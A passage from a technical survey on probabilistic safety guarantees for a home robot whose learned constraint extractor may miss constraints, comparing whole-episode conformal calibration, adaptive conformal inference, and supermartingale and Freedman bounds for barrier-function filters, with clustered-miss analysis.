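$$S = \max_i \frac{s_i}{w_i}, \qquad C_i = \{c : s_i(c) \le \hat q\, w_i\}.$$

The same proof works as long as the designer fixes the rule for the weights without looking at the calibration episodes. With $w_i = 0.9$ while the arm blocks the view, $w_i = 0.3$ otherwise and a calibrated $\hat q$ of 1.1, the thresholds are 0.99 and 0.33. The filter still enforces any candidate with at least 1% confidence while the view is blocked, but for the rest of the minute it enforces only those with at least 67%. The weights can depend on anything the robot knows when it makes the query, such as the position of its own arm. Estimating the weights takes additional episodes.

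Scaling by time doesn't help if the difficulty lies in the scenario itself, as it did for Yuan and colleagues. Ambiguous instructions had two correct options, which couldn't both receive more than half of the probability, so almost all of these scenarios scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Most scenarios with clear instructions scored below 0.5, and on the real robot most scored below 0.2. Since half of the calibration set was ambiguous, the threshold for 85% coverage had to lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and the robot used the same threshold for clear instructions.

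The more queries an episode contains, the higher its worst score tends to be, so a threshold from one-minute recordings doesn't guarantee the same coverage for a two-minute task. If each minute of the longer task resembles a recorded episode, the designer can add the two error probabilities and claim an error probability of at most 10%, but this relies on the union bound again. The threshold still holds if a task ends early, because the worst of the first forty scores can't be higher than the worst of all sixty. A robot that may run indefinitely needs a time limit, because without one it never completes an episode to calibrate on.

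Episodes can differ in length, as the missions in S-ATLAS do, if the recordings contain the same mixture of lengths as deployment. Calibrating on whole episodes also accounts for the cluttered kitchen, where multiplying two averages understated the risk. One recorded episode in ten comes from such a kitchen, and its score is the worst of its 240 queries. But the 5% is still an average over all kitchens. If every miss occurred in the cluttered tenth, half of those episodes could contain a miss.

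Finally, the designer needs a label for every query. If a person labels only every tenth image, the maximum and the guarantee cover only six of the episode's sixty queries. Labelling mistakes also matter more than they would with single queries. Suppose the person names the wrong object in one image out of a thousand, independently, and the extractor rightly gives that object almost no confidence. Then 5.8% of sixty-query episodes contain such a mistake and score close to 1. Only 5% of episodes may score above the threshold, so with enough episodes the threshold is also close to 1, and the filter enforces nearly every candidate. Omitting a true constraint from the labels is worse, because it lowers the score and the guarantee doesn't cover that constraint.

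### How much smaller the sets are

If calibration data are unlimited and both methods use a single threshold for all queries, the whole-episode threshold is never higher than the union-bound threshold. Whole-episode calibration picks the lowest threshold that the worst score exceeds in at most 5% of episodes. The union-bound threshold also meets this condition, because its per-query miss rates add up to at most 5%.

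It may be only slightly lower, though. If the sixty scores are independent, whole-episode calibration allows a per-query miss rate of 0.0855%, compared with 0.0833% under the union bound. If the scores within each episode are all equal, it allows 5%. The reduction in set size therefore depends on how far the scores within an episode rise and fall together.

When the union bound gives each step its own threshold, as Lindemann and colleagues did with their radii for pedestrians, an unscaled worst-error score can become the more conservative method. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, addressed this by weighting the time steps and optimising the weights on an additional dataset. They tested the method on predictors of pedestrian movement and of an F-16's altitude, and describe the resulting regions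 as not conservative.

Rezaei, Sattari and colleagues (2026) provide detailed measurements from outside robotics in *TRACE-CRC*. They predicted how a simulated radio channel changes over the next twenty time steps. They chose a radius for the region around each prediction, aiming for all twenty regions to contain the true channel in 90% of sequences. They used 300 sequences for calibration and 700 for testing.

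| Method | Mean radius | Sequences with all 20 steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| Each step calibrated separately at 90% | 10.73 | 71.0% |
| Bonferroni correction over the 20 steps | 20.00 | 96.8% |
| Worst excess over a typical error for each step | 14.30 | 90.3% |
| TRACE-CRC | 13.64 | 93.3% |
| One radius for all steps, with TRACE-CRC's final test | 24.37 | 95.7% |

The method in the third row estimates a typical high error for each step, then calibrates on the largest amount by which a sequence's errors exceed these estimates. Its mean radius is 28% smaller than with the Bonferroni correction, partly because the Bonferroni regions covered more sequences than required. TRACE-CRC divides each error by the typical error for its step, calibrates easy and hard sequences separately, and then uses additional held-out sequences to test how far it can shrink the radii.

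The variant in the last row shows how much the scaling matters. It keeps the final test but uses the same radius at every step, and its regions are wider than those of the Bonferroni correction. Rezaei and colleagues also tried the worst-error score without scaling. It covered 88.2% of sequences, slightly below the target, and its regions were also much wider than TRACE-CRC's.

These percentages may not carry over to a constraint extractor. The radio predictor feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors grow over the twenty steps, and a single radius has to be large enough for the last step. An extractor that receives a new image every second has no such built-in error growth, although its errors may increase when the arm blocks the view. Ren et al., Wang et al. and Yuan et al. compared their sets with those of other methods, but not with sets from a per-query correction, so no one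 has yet measured how many unnecessary constraints whole-episode calibration would avoid in the kitchen.

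## Third position: steer the running error rate during deployment

Whole-episode calibration works only while new episodes resemble the recorded ones. If the household changes its lamps or the manufacturer updates the robot's controller, the 5% guarantee no longer applies. A robot could instead correct its threshold as it works, enforcing more candidates after a miss and slightly fewer after each correct answer. This method is called adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Its bound on the long-run miss rate doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds however the scene, the extractor or the robot's behaviour changes, even if the filter itself causes the change.

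Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of twelve stocks, with a target of 90% coverage. Averaged over two-year windows, its coverage stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. A fixed level did much worse on some stocks and failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis.

### The update rule and its bound

ACI replaces the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ with a level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every query. The threshold is now the calibration score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha_t)\rceil$, so a lower level means a longer list of constraints. Below zero, the filter enforces every candidate. Above 1, it enforces none. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if query $t$ is a miss and 0 otherwise. After each query the robot sets

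$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target and $\eta$ is the step size. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.0495 and a correct answer raises it by 0.0005, so it takes 99 correct answers to offset one miss.

Adding up the updates over $T$ queries gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t \;=\; \alpha T + \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\eta}.$$

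The number of misses can exceed $\alpha T$ only if the level has fallen, and the level can't fall far. Once it is below zero, the filter enforces everything, the next query can't be a miss, and the level rises again. It therefore never drops below $-\eta$. It never exceeds $1+\eta$ either, because an empty list always produces a miss. These limits give the bound

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{T\eta}.$$

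The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so even an adversary who knew the threshold and chose each image to cause an error couldn't push the long-run error rate above the target.

The bound requires little of the filter, which could meet it while ignoring its camera. If the filter enforced every candidate for 99 queries and none on the hundredth, then repeated that cycle, it would miss at most 1% of the time in the long run.

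For the robot carrying the glass, with 60 queries and a starting level of 1%, the bound on the average miss rate is about 36%, which allows 21 misses in a minute. This is too pessimistic for a robot that starts at 1%, because the exact sum allows at most $0.6+0.2+1=1.8$ misses, so at most one can occur. After that miss, the level stays below zero for the rest of the minute and the filter enforces everything.

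But a robot that resets the level to 1% at the start of every task can miss once in every task. To keep the long-run miss rate at 1%, it has to carry the level over from one task to the next. After 33 tasks without a miss, the level has climbed from 1% to 100% and the filter enforces nothing. If the next kitchen is difficult, the robot can then miss 21 times in a row before the level falls below zero.

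The climb happens because ACI moves the error rate towards the target from both sides, so it makes an extractor with an error rate below 1% err more often. A designer can prevent this by capping the level at the target. The upper limit on misses still holds, since a cap can only lower the level, and any sixty consecutive queries then contain at most one miss. However, the robot loses the shorter lists it would have had in easy kitchens.

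### What a 1% running rate means for a hundred tasks

A running rate of 1% over 100 tasks could mean 60 misses in 6,000 queries, with one miss in each of 60 tasks or all 60 in a single task. Without the cap, both can happen at the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used. If all 60 misses occur in the last task, the level climbs from 1% to 30.7% over the first 99 tasks, then falls back to 1% during the misses. With a step size of 0.05, no task can contain more than 21 misses, so the 60 misses must affect at least three tasks.

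The range is therefore about as wide as it was for calibration on single queries. A large step size makes the bad end of the range more likely, because enforcing everything after a miss spreads the misses over more tasks.

Dividing the error budget works here too. With a target of 0.083% per query, there are at most five misses per hundred tasks in the long run, so at most five tasks in a hundred contain one. If the designer also caps the level at the target and uses the minimum of 1,199 calibration scores, the same limit holds for every hundred consecutive tasks. Any level below the target then gives an infinite threshold, so the robot enforces every candidate and cannot miss. After a miss, it takes 1,199 correct answers to get back to the target, so misses are at least 1,200 queries apart. However, this means the robot enforces every candidate for about twenty tasks after each miss.

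### Safety filters that adapt online

*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2024) applies ACI to robots that move with unknown noise. The controller predicts the value of the barrier condition, measures the prediction error, and subtracts a margin based on those errors from later conditions. In simulations with up to 30 robots, repeated with 20 random seeds, robots using this controller avoided collisions, while robots using a plain barrier function collided.

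Their theorem guarantees that the probability of being safe, averaged over the $H$ steps that the controller plans ahead, is at least $1-\alpha-(\alpha+\eta)/(H\eta)$. With their settings of $\alpha=0.05$ and $H=8$, a step size of $\eta=0.05$ would give a bound of 70%, and the bound stays below 82.5% for any step size. The simulated robots did far better than that, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

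*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the robot's caution directly, without a prediction set. The designer chooses a loss that measures how badly a decision turned out and a single parameter that sets how cautious the controller is. The same kind of update then keeps the average loss near a target, provided some setting of the parameter is cautious enough to bring the loss down.

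*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) builds this into a barrier-function filter. The filter adds the caution number to the barrier condition for each pedestrian. The loss measures how much looser this condition was than the one the robot would have used if it had known the pedestrians' true paths. For any sequence of paths, the average loss is at most the target plus a term that shrinks as $1/T$. The theorem assumes that prediction errors are bounded and that the quadratic program always has a solution. The size of the shrinking term also depends on how cautious a setting must be to be safe, which the designer may not know.

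Huriot and Sibai say that steering the running error rate doesn't guarantee collision avoidance. They tested a virtual robot among pedestrians from recorded videos of the Stanford campus. In one scene, the robot without adaptation was in collision for 14 video frames and reached its goal in 13.9 seconds. With the two strictest targets, it had no collisions but took 19.2 seconds. With the loosest target, it was in collision for 18 frames. A robot that knew the pedestrians' future paths but did not adapt was still in collision for 13 frames, because its motors followed the commanded velocity imperfectly.

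ACoFi, which Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai presented in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), switches between two controllers. A neural network estimates how safe the robot can remain after taking the action that its task controller proposes. If the estimate is too low, a learned safe controller takes over. ACI sets the switching threshold based on how much earlier estimates exceeded new ones made a step later. In the long run, the task controller acts and the learned safety value then falls below a chosen margin on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of steps. This bound covers only the network's own values, and the paper calls it a "soft safety guarantee".

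In 25 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, a car used camera images to steer towards a series of goals. Without a filter, it spent an average of 287.2 steps per run in states that the network rated unsafe. A fixed switching threshold reduced this to 140.1, and ACoFi with a 10% target reduced it to 19.9. The car also reached fewer goals per run, falling from 5.92 without a filter to 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with ACoFi. With a 50% target, ACoFi had only 54.1 unsafe steps per run, so the target predicted the actual rate poorly.

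Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, needed a margin that covers a quadcopter's whole planning horizon of ten steps. The true disturbance over that horizon is known only once it has passed, so the method rotates through ten thresholds and updates each one after its horizon ends. Their theorem concerns the long-run share of planning instants at which the next ten steps are all safe. In a simulated flight through wind with a 90% target, the margin covered the true disturbance 98.77% of the time. A margin from a conventional disturbance estimator covered it 50% of the time, and the quadcopter using it hit an obstacle. But the theorem's long-run guarantee implies very little about a flight this short, which was planned to last five seconds at 20 updates per second, so each threshold changed only about ten times.

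Fewer papers report how many whole episodes were safe. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) found that, for learned cruise-control policies, 318 of 360 episodes were safe throughout with an adaptive margin, compared with 302 with a static one, but the adaptive margin made the ride 9.11% jerkier. A filter that enforced all eight candidate barrier constraints had the highest rate of safe episodes in the paper's main comparison.

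### Combining the online radius with a trajectory-level one

Online and whole-episode calibration can be combined. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) study filters that rely on a world model, a network that predicts the robot's next internal state. At each step, their method measures the distance $e_t$ between the predicted state and the one inferred from the next camera image. ACI turns these errors into a radius $q_t$, and the filter judges an action by the worst state within that radius.

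ACI sometimes calls for an infinite radius, which would include states that make no physical sense. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius at $q_{\max}$. For each of 100 recorded trajectories, they find the radius that all but 10% of the errors stay within, and then take the conformal 95% quantile of those radii. Their theorem is

$$P\!\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big[e_t>\min(q_t,q_{\max})\big]\le \alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+r_T\right)\ge 1-\alpha_{\text{cal}},$$

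where $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ is the 10%, $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ is 5%, and $r_T$ is the error term in ACI's bound. With the simulation's ACI target of 20% and step size of 0.05, the limit on the fraction is $0.3+17/T$. For 60 steps, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 95% that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 35 of them. For fewer than 25 steps, the limit is above 100%. The 95% is the probability that a *fraction of prediction errors* stays within a limit. It is not the probability of an episode without collisions, or even of an episode without a single error beyond the radius.

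The filter did well in 480 hardware runs, in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were ten steps old, it rescued twice as many of the throws that would otherwise have failed as the best competing filter did. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee, and that the filter's recovery actions may break the exchangeability that the cap depends on.

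For a constraint extractor, taking the *larger* of the two thresholds would preserve more of the guarantees. The filter would then enforce every candidate that passes either the whole-episode threshold or the ACI threshold. A new episode would contain a miss with probability at most 5% if it is exchangeable with the recorded ones, and ACI would still limit the running miss rate if it is not. The lists of enforced constraints would be at least as long as with whole-episode calibration alone. Cao and Bansal did not test this variant.

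### When could the robot learn that it missed a constraint?

ACI can only correct errors that the robot detects. Cao and Bansal show this with ACoFi, whose error signal compares the network with itself. When a simulated car entered a slippery zone that made it 1.5 times as fast, the signal stayed at zero for several steps, the threshold did not adapt, and the car crashed.

A robot that predicts a pedestrian's position can measure its error by looking again a moment later, but looking again at a laptop doesn't reveal that water would ruin it. A later image can show that the extractor overlooked an object, such as a phone hidden behind a bowl, but the rule about that object has to come from another source.

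If a person checks every answer, there is no need for a predictor, as Gammerman and Vovk point out in *Hedging predictions in machine learning*. They suggest using teachers who give labels late or only occasionally, but late and occasional feedback both weaken the guarantee within a task.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that if the truth arrives $\tau$ queries late, ACI splits into $\tau$ separate copies that take turns. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses the same technique for a learner that chooses when to request the truth. With the level capped at 1% and a step size of 0.05, each copy can miss once before it reacts. A ten-second delay therefore allows ten misses in the minute, and if the truth arrives only after the task, all sixty queries can be misses. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the ratio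 between the delay and how long errors stay correlated largely determined performance for some processes but was less informative for others. A ten-second delay may matter little if the sun stays on the screen for an hour.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) addresses the case where a robot sees an expert's label only occasionally, and *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) gives a more general method. One simple scheme checks each answer with probability 10% and multiplies the corrections by ten. The corrections are then right on average, but the limit on the expected number of misses in the first minute rises from 1.8 to 10.7.

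The checks have to be random. A bystander who calls out only when the glass is heading for the laptop will not notice misses at other times. If the robot counts silence as a correct answer, it will treat those misses as correct, raising the level and shortening the list. A slower, stronger model could check more answers than a person, but ACI would then control how often the extractor disagrees with that model, which may also be wrong about laptops.

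It may be most practical for a person to review the recording after each task. ACI can then update once per task, using the worst score in the episode. With 99 recorded episodes, a 5% target, a capped level and a step size of 0.01, at most ten of the first hundred tasks and 55 of the first thousand can contain a miss, whatever changes in the home. The number of tasks with a miss is the right quantity to limit, but someone has to review every task for as long as the robot is in use.

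## Fourth position: let the barrier function absorb occasional misses

Most misses don't ruin the laptop, but the union bound, whole-episode calibration and ACI all count every miss as if it could. Suppose the glass is 27 cm from the forbidden column when the extractor omits the laptop constraint, and the arm never moves faster than 3 cm/s. One second later the glass is still at least 24 cm away, and the next correct answer restores the constraint. From 27 cm it takes ten misses to carry the glass over the keyboard, and a robot that misses on 1% of its queries will rarely make ten in a minute. A bound based on how much closer each miss can bring the glass to the laptop should therefore be much lower than one that treats every miss as a spill.

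*A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a similar argument for groups of moving agents. Two agents collide only if the barrier filter lets their time to collision fall too low and an emergency manoeuvre then fails. If the filter fails in this way with probability at most $\rho$ and the manoeuvre works with probability at least $p_B$, the pair collides with probability at most $(1-p_B)\rho$. The robot with the glass has no such backup during a missed second, because it cannot detect that it is losing margin and so nothing triggers an emergency manoeuvre. Its only protection is the distance it started with.

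### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

Let $D$ be the full margin, a distance beyond which extra room counts for nothing, here 30 cm. The scaled loss of margin after step $k$ is

$$B_k = 1-\frac{\min(h_k,\,D)}{D}.$$

The loss is 0 at full margin, 0.1 at 27 cm, 1 at the edge of the column, and above 1 inside it.

A *supermartingale* is a random sequence $W_0, W_1, \dots$ whose next value, given everything that has happened so far, is on average no higher than the current one:

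$$E[W_{k+1} \mid \text{past}] \le W_k.$$

A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game behaves this way. Ville's inequality concerns supermartingales that never become negative. It limits the probability that such a sequence ever reaches a level $\lambda$:

$$P\Big(\max_k W_k \ge \lambda\Big) \le \frac{W_0}{\lambda}.$$

For example, suppose a gambler starts an unfavourable game with €10, can't go into debt, and stops on reaching €100. A stopping rule can't make the game favourable, so the gambler ends with at most €10 on average. If more than 10% of such gamblers reached €100, the average would be above €10, so at most 10% can reach it.

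Now suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the robot's loss of margin rises by at most $c$ per step on average. The loss itself is then not a supermartingale, because it may rise. Adding the increase still allowed over the remaining steps turns it into one:

$$W_k = B_k + c\,(K-k).$$

With each step, the first term rises by at most $c$ on average and the second falls by exactly $c$. $W_k$ is never negative during the $K$ steps, and it is above 1 whenever the glass is inside the column. Ville's inequality with $\lambda=1$ therefore gives

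$$P(\text{the glass enters the column within } K \text{ steps}) \;\le\; B_0 + cK.$$

The control theorist Harold Kushner developed bounds of this kind in the 1960s to study the stability of random systems. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) derives this particular bound as a special case of a broader theorem and uses the theorem to design controllers. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses the same form, giving the probability of staying safe for $N$ steps as at least $1-(\eta+\beta N)$, where $\eta$ limits the initial loss and $\beta$ corresponds to $c$.

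### Putting the query errors into the bound

For the home robot, three assumptions determine $c$. Whatever has happened so far, the next query is a miss with probability at most 1%. A miss costs at most 10% of the full margin. On covered steps, where the calibrated answer contains the true constraint, the margin doesn't shrink on average. The expected loss per step is then at most $0.01\times 0.1 = 0.001$. If the glass starts at 90% of full margin, the bound for sixty steps is

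$$0.1 + 60\times 0.001 = 16\%,$$

compared with 60% from the union bound.

The 10% depends on how fast the arm may move. In a task of $T$ seconds with $K$ queries, a miss lasts $T/K$ seconds, so at a top speed of $v$ it costs at most $vT/(KD)$ of the margin. With a miss rate of $\alpha$, the misses contribute

$$cK = \alpha\,\frac{vT}{D}.$$

At 1%, 3 cm/s, 60 seconds and 30 cm, this bound is 6%. It doesn't depend on the number of queries. A robot that queried twenty times a second would have 1,200 chances to miss, but each miss would have a twentieth of the effect, so the bound would still be 6%, while the union bound would be 1,200%.

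At 40 cm/s, though, the misses contribute 80% and the total is 90%, worse than the union bound. The speed limit also has to apply in every direction, because the dangerous direction is unknown during a miss. At 3 cm/s the glass travels 1.8 m in a minute, which may be just enough for this task but would be very slow for clearing a table.

### How much of the 16% is slack

Ten of the sixteen percentage points come from the starting position and would remain even if the extractor never missed. The other six come from the misses. These figures may overstate the risk, depending on what the arm does on covered steps.

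The assumption requires only that covered steps preserve the margin on average. An arm could satisfy it by holding still for 59 seconds and then, in the last second, jumping either back to full margin or just past the edge of the column, with odds that keep the average unchanged. Such an arm spills water over the laptop in nearly 16% of episodes, so the bound can't be improved much without further assumptions.

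Real arms don't move like that. If every covered step leaves the distance unchanged, the glass enters the column only after ten misses, and the ten points for the starting position are all slack. The other six points are nearly all slack too, because with at most a 1% chance of a miss on each query given the past, the probability of ten or more misses in sixty queries is below one in a billion.

Santoyo and colleagues found sizeable gaps between their bounds and simulated failure rates even over two steps. In a population model with two variables, their upper bounds on the probability of failure were 6.9%, 34.2% and 57.4% at three noise levels, while the simulated failure rates were 0.6%, 5.1% and 11.8%. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) explains why engineers accept such gaps. Dynamic programming could in principle compute the exact probability of staying safe, but it usually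 requires too much computation, and a barrier function provides a lower bound with less.

A filter that moves the glass back towards full margin after a miss should be safer than one that only holds its position, but the bound from Santoyo and colleagues' theorem is only slightly lower for it. In the example the bound falls from 16% to 15.2%, and faster recovery doesn't lower it further.

### Freedman's inequality

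Ville's inequality uses only the average change in the margin. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, replace it with Freedman's inequality, which also uses the size and variance of the changes. Measure everything in units of the full margin. Suppose that in any one step the margin falls at most $b$ below its expected value and has variance at most $\sigma^2$, given the past. Then the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps is at most

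$$\left(\frac{\xi^2}{\ell+\xi^2}\right)^{\ell+\xi^2} e^{\ell}, \qquad \ell=\frac{h_0-cK}{b}, \qquad \xi^2=\frac{\sigma^2K}{b^2}.$$

$\ell$ is the margin left after the expected losses, measured in worst-case drops, and $\xi^2$ is the total variance on the same scale. If covered steps leave the glass where it was, then $b=0.1$, $\ell=8.4$ and $\xi^2$ is about 0.6, which gives a bound of about one in ten million.

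That figure is very sensitive to random movement on covered steps. The table gives the bound for the home robot if the glass also moves a fixed distance each second, towards or away from the column with equal probability.

| Random drift per covered second | Freedman bound for 60 seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00001% |
| 0.3 cm | 0.0009% |
| 0.6 cm | 0.1% |
| 0.9 cm | 1.4% |
| 1.5 cm | 14% |

With a drift of 1.5 cm the true probability is about 2%, so the bound is still several times too high.

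Drift weakens the Ville bound even more because, unlike Freedman's inequality, it needs a cap on the margin. A glass at exactly 30 cm loses 5% of the margin if it drifts 1.5 cm inwards but gains nothing if it drifts outwards, so the average loss there is 2.5% per step. Over sixty steps, the allowance for drift alone is 150%, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Cosner and colleagues tested their bound in 5,000 simulated trials of a simplified two-legged robot walking around a round obstacle. They measured safety by the distance to the obstacle, which has no upper limit, so the Ville version didn't apply. Their bound decreased smoothly as the disturbances shrank, though they note that it isn't necessarily tight. They did not test it on hardware.

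Other papers also include the variance in such bounds. Jang and Kim's *Upper Bound on Escape Probability for Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* keeps Ville's inequality but constructs a supermartingale that accounts for how fast the variance grows. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) constructs an exponential supermartingale for robots that must estimate their own state.

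### The miss rate has to hold given the past

Like the product bound, the supermartingale argument requires a miss rate of at most 1% given the past, which split conformal prediction doesn't ensure. The earlier example's extractor has an average miss rate of 1%, but its rate is 0.1% in nine kitchens out of ten and 9.1% in the tenth, which is sunny. In the sunny kitchen, the expected loss per step is 0.0091 instead of 0.001, and the bound is 65%.

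The 16% bound still holds as an average over all kitchens, by a simpler argument. The probability that the glass enters the column can't exceed the average loss of margin at the moment it enters or, if it never does, when the task ends. That average is at most the initial loss plus, for each query, the miss rate times the amount a miss can add to the loss. The sum uses only ordinary per-query rates, so marginal coverage is enough, provided that the 1% applies to the robot as deployed. The other two assumptions still have to hold whatever has happened before. In the example, nine kitchens have a bound of 10.6% and one has 64.6%, which average to 16%.

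With only marginal coverage, however, the six percentage points for misses are no longer an overestimate. Suppose that 6% of episodes contain ten misses each, spread evenly over the sixty positions, and the rest contain none. Every query then has a miss rate of 1%, and water passes over the laptop in 6% of episodes even if the arm holds still on covered steps.

A designer who puts a conformal miss rate into Freedman's inequality would badly underestimate the risk. In the sunny kitchen, 4.3% of episodes contain ten or more misses, even if misses are independent. That is about 0.4% of all episodes, or roughly forty thousand times the one in ten million that the inequality gave above. Misses that persist from one second to the next could raise that share further.

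*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) comes closest to the bound that the home robot needs. It assumes a known lower limit on the probability that a new measurement detects an unsafe region, depending on where the region lies relative to the robot. It uses supermartingales and Ville's inequality to convert this limit into a bound on the probability that the robot enters an undetected unsafe region at any time during a trajectory. It also reserves part of the total risk for worst-case environments, where the assumed detection probabilities may be wrong, and adds that part by the union bound. A designer could treat sunny kitchens as such environments, but would have to reserve 10% of the risk for them. The designer would also have to know how common sunny kitchens are, which calibration on single queries doesn't measure.

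Another way to get a rate that holds given the past is to require it in every safe state. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) does this for random disturbances such as slippery ground. If the barrier condition holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ from every safe state, the robot stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. The proof assumes that disturbances have the same distribution at every time and in every state, but an extractor's errors are distributed differently in sunny and shaded kitchens. The bound also doesn't improve when the robot has more margin. With a failure rate of 1% per step and sixty steps, it allows a 45% chance of unsafe motion, the same as the product bound for misses.

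In simulations with a failure rate of 10% per step, this theorem guaranteed only a 12% chance of staying safe for 20 steps, and all the new filters did far better. Mestres and colleagues attribute the gap partly to checking each state separately and ignoring the rest of the trajectory. They also tried one of their filters on a real four-legged robot crossing a slippery, slanted ramp, after recording 5,000 steps of disturbance data on the same course. The robot stayed within the limits in four of five runs with this filter, but consistently left them with a standard barrier filter or no filter. These results show that the filter helps, but five runs are too few to check a probability.

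### Ordinary barrier filters spend the margin themselves

The remaining assumption, that the margin doesn't shrink on covered steps, is false for an ordinary CBF filter. Under the condition $\dot h \ge -kh$ with $k=2$ per second and a speed limit of 3 cm/s, a controller that heads for the laptop can bring the glass from 27 cm away to less than 1 cm away in nine seconds, even if every answer is correct. A single miss can then let the controller move the glass over the keyboard.

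Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, extend Kushner's results to filters that let the margin shrink. In discrete time, the filter requires the expected margin after a step to be at least a fraction $a$ of the current one. If the margin has an upper limit $D$, then

$$P(\text{unsafe within } K \text{ steps}) \;\le\; 1-\frac{h_0}{D}\,a^K.$$

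With $a=0.99$ and the same start at 90%, the bound is 51% after sixty steps with no misses. Their theorem gives 55% when misses are included, barely better than the union bound. With $k=2$ per second and one-second steps, $a$ is only 0.135 and the bound is almost 100%.

If nothing disturbs the arm and there are no misses, the true probability of unsafe motion is zero, so the 51% bound is entirely slack. But a miss at close range is dangerous, and a sharper inequality can't remove that danger.

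Cosner and colleagues also found that noise can erode the margin even when it is equally likely to push the robot left or right. One of their simulated robots walks along a path 1 m wide, with the barrier function $h = 0.25 - y^2$, where $y$ is its sideways distance in metres from the middle. Random sideways movement lowers the average of $h$ by the variance of that movement. A standard filter calculates $h$ at the expected position, so it misses this loss, while theirs subtracts a correction for it. In 50 simulated runs per controller, their filter had the fewest and smallest violations. They describe the bound as often "quite conservative".

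Mestres and colleagues later compared this martingale filter with their own in 400 simulated runs per method. The martingale filter could still find permissible commands at higher noise levels than theirs could, but it did not reach the same level of safety.

To get the 16%, the designer of the home robot would have to set $a=1$ within 30 cm of the column. The filter would then block every deliberate approach and reserve the whole margin for misses. This in effect extends the forbidden column by 30 cm on each side, so a laptop 25 cm deep gets a zone 85 cm deep, enough to block an 80 cm table from front to back. A smaller reserve would leave more room, but with a 15 cm margin and the same speed limit, each miss would use up twice the share of the margin, so the contribution of the misses would rise from 6% to 12%.

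## Do errors within an episode come together, and does that help or hurt?

Misses may come in runs, for example if sunlight on the laptop's screen confuses the extractor for ten seconds at a time. This clustering lowers the episode miss probability, but it can greatly raise the probability of unsafe motion, because a long run of misses gives the glass time to reach the laptop.

A two-state Markov chain puts numbers on both effects. In this model, the chance that a query is a miss depends only on whether the previous query was one. Let $\alpha$ be the overall miss rate and $r$ the probability that a miss follows a miss. To keep the overall rate at $\alpha$, a miss has to follow a correct answer with probability

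$$s = \frac{\alpha(1-r)}{1-\alpha}.$$

An episode of $M$ queries has no miss if the first answer is correct and no run of misses starts later, so

$$P(N \ge 1) = 1-(1-\alpha)(1-s)^{M-1}.$$

For the home robot, $\alpha$ is 1% and $M$ is 60. If $r$ is also 1%, the misses are independent and the episode miss probability is 45%, as before. If $r$ is 90%, $s$ falls to about 0.1% and the episode miss probability falls to 6.7%. Episodes still average 0.6 misses, but a few have about nine each and the rest have none.

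Now suppose the glass is three seconds from the forbidden column, and any correct answer lets the filter restore that distance. Water then passes over the laptop only after three misses in a row. If misses are independent, three consecutive queries all miss with probability one in a million, and 0.006% of episodes contain three misses in a row. With $r$ at 90%, a first miss is followed by two more with probability $0.9^2$, or 81%, and 5.3% of episodes contain three in a row. Clustering makes an episode nearly seven times less likely to contain any miss, but makes water about 900 times more likely to pass over the laptop.

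| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Any miss in 60 queries | Three in a row | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 45% | 0.006% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 27% | 7.1% | 0.05% |
| 67% | 19% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The middle columns show that more persistence isn't always worse. An episode contains on average roughly $M\alpha(1-r)r^{k-1}$ runs of at least $k$ misses. This number is largest when $r = 1-1/k$, which makes the average run exactly $k$ queries long. So a robot three seconds from the hazard faces the most risk when runs average about three seconds. If runs are longer at the same miss rate, there are fewer of them. Outside the Markov model the risk can be higher still. If every run lasted exactly three queries and no episode had more than one, 20% of episodes would contain a run.

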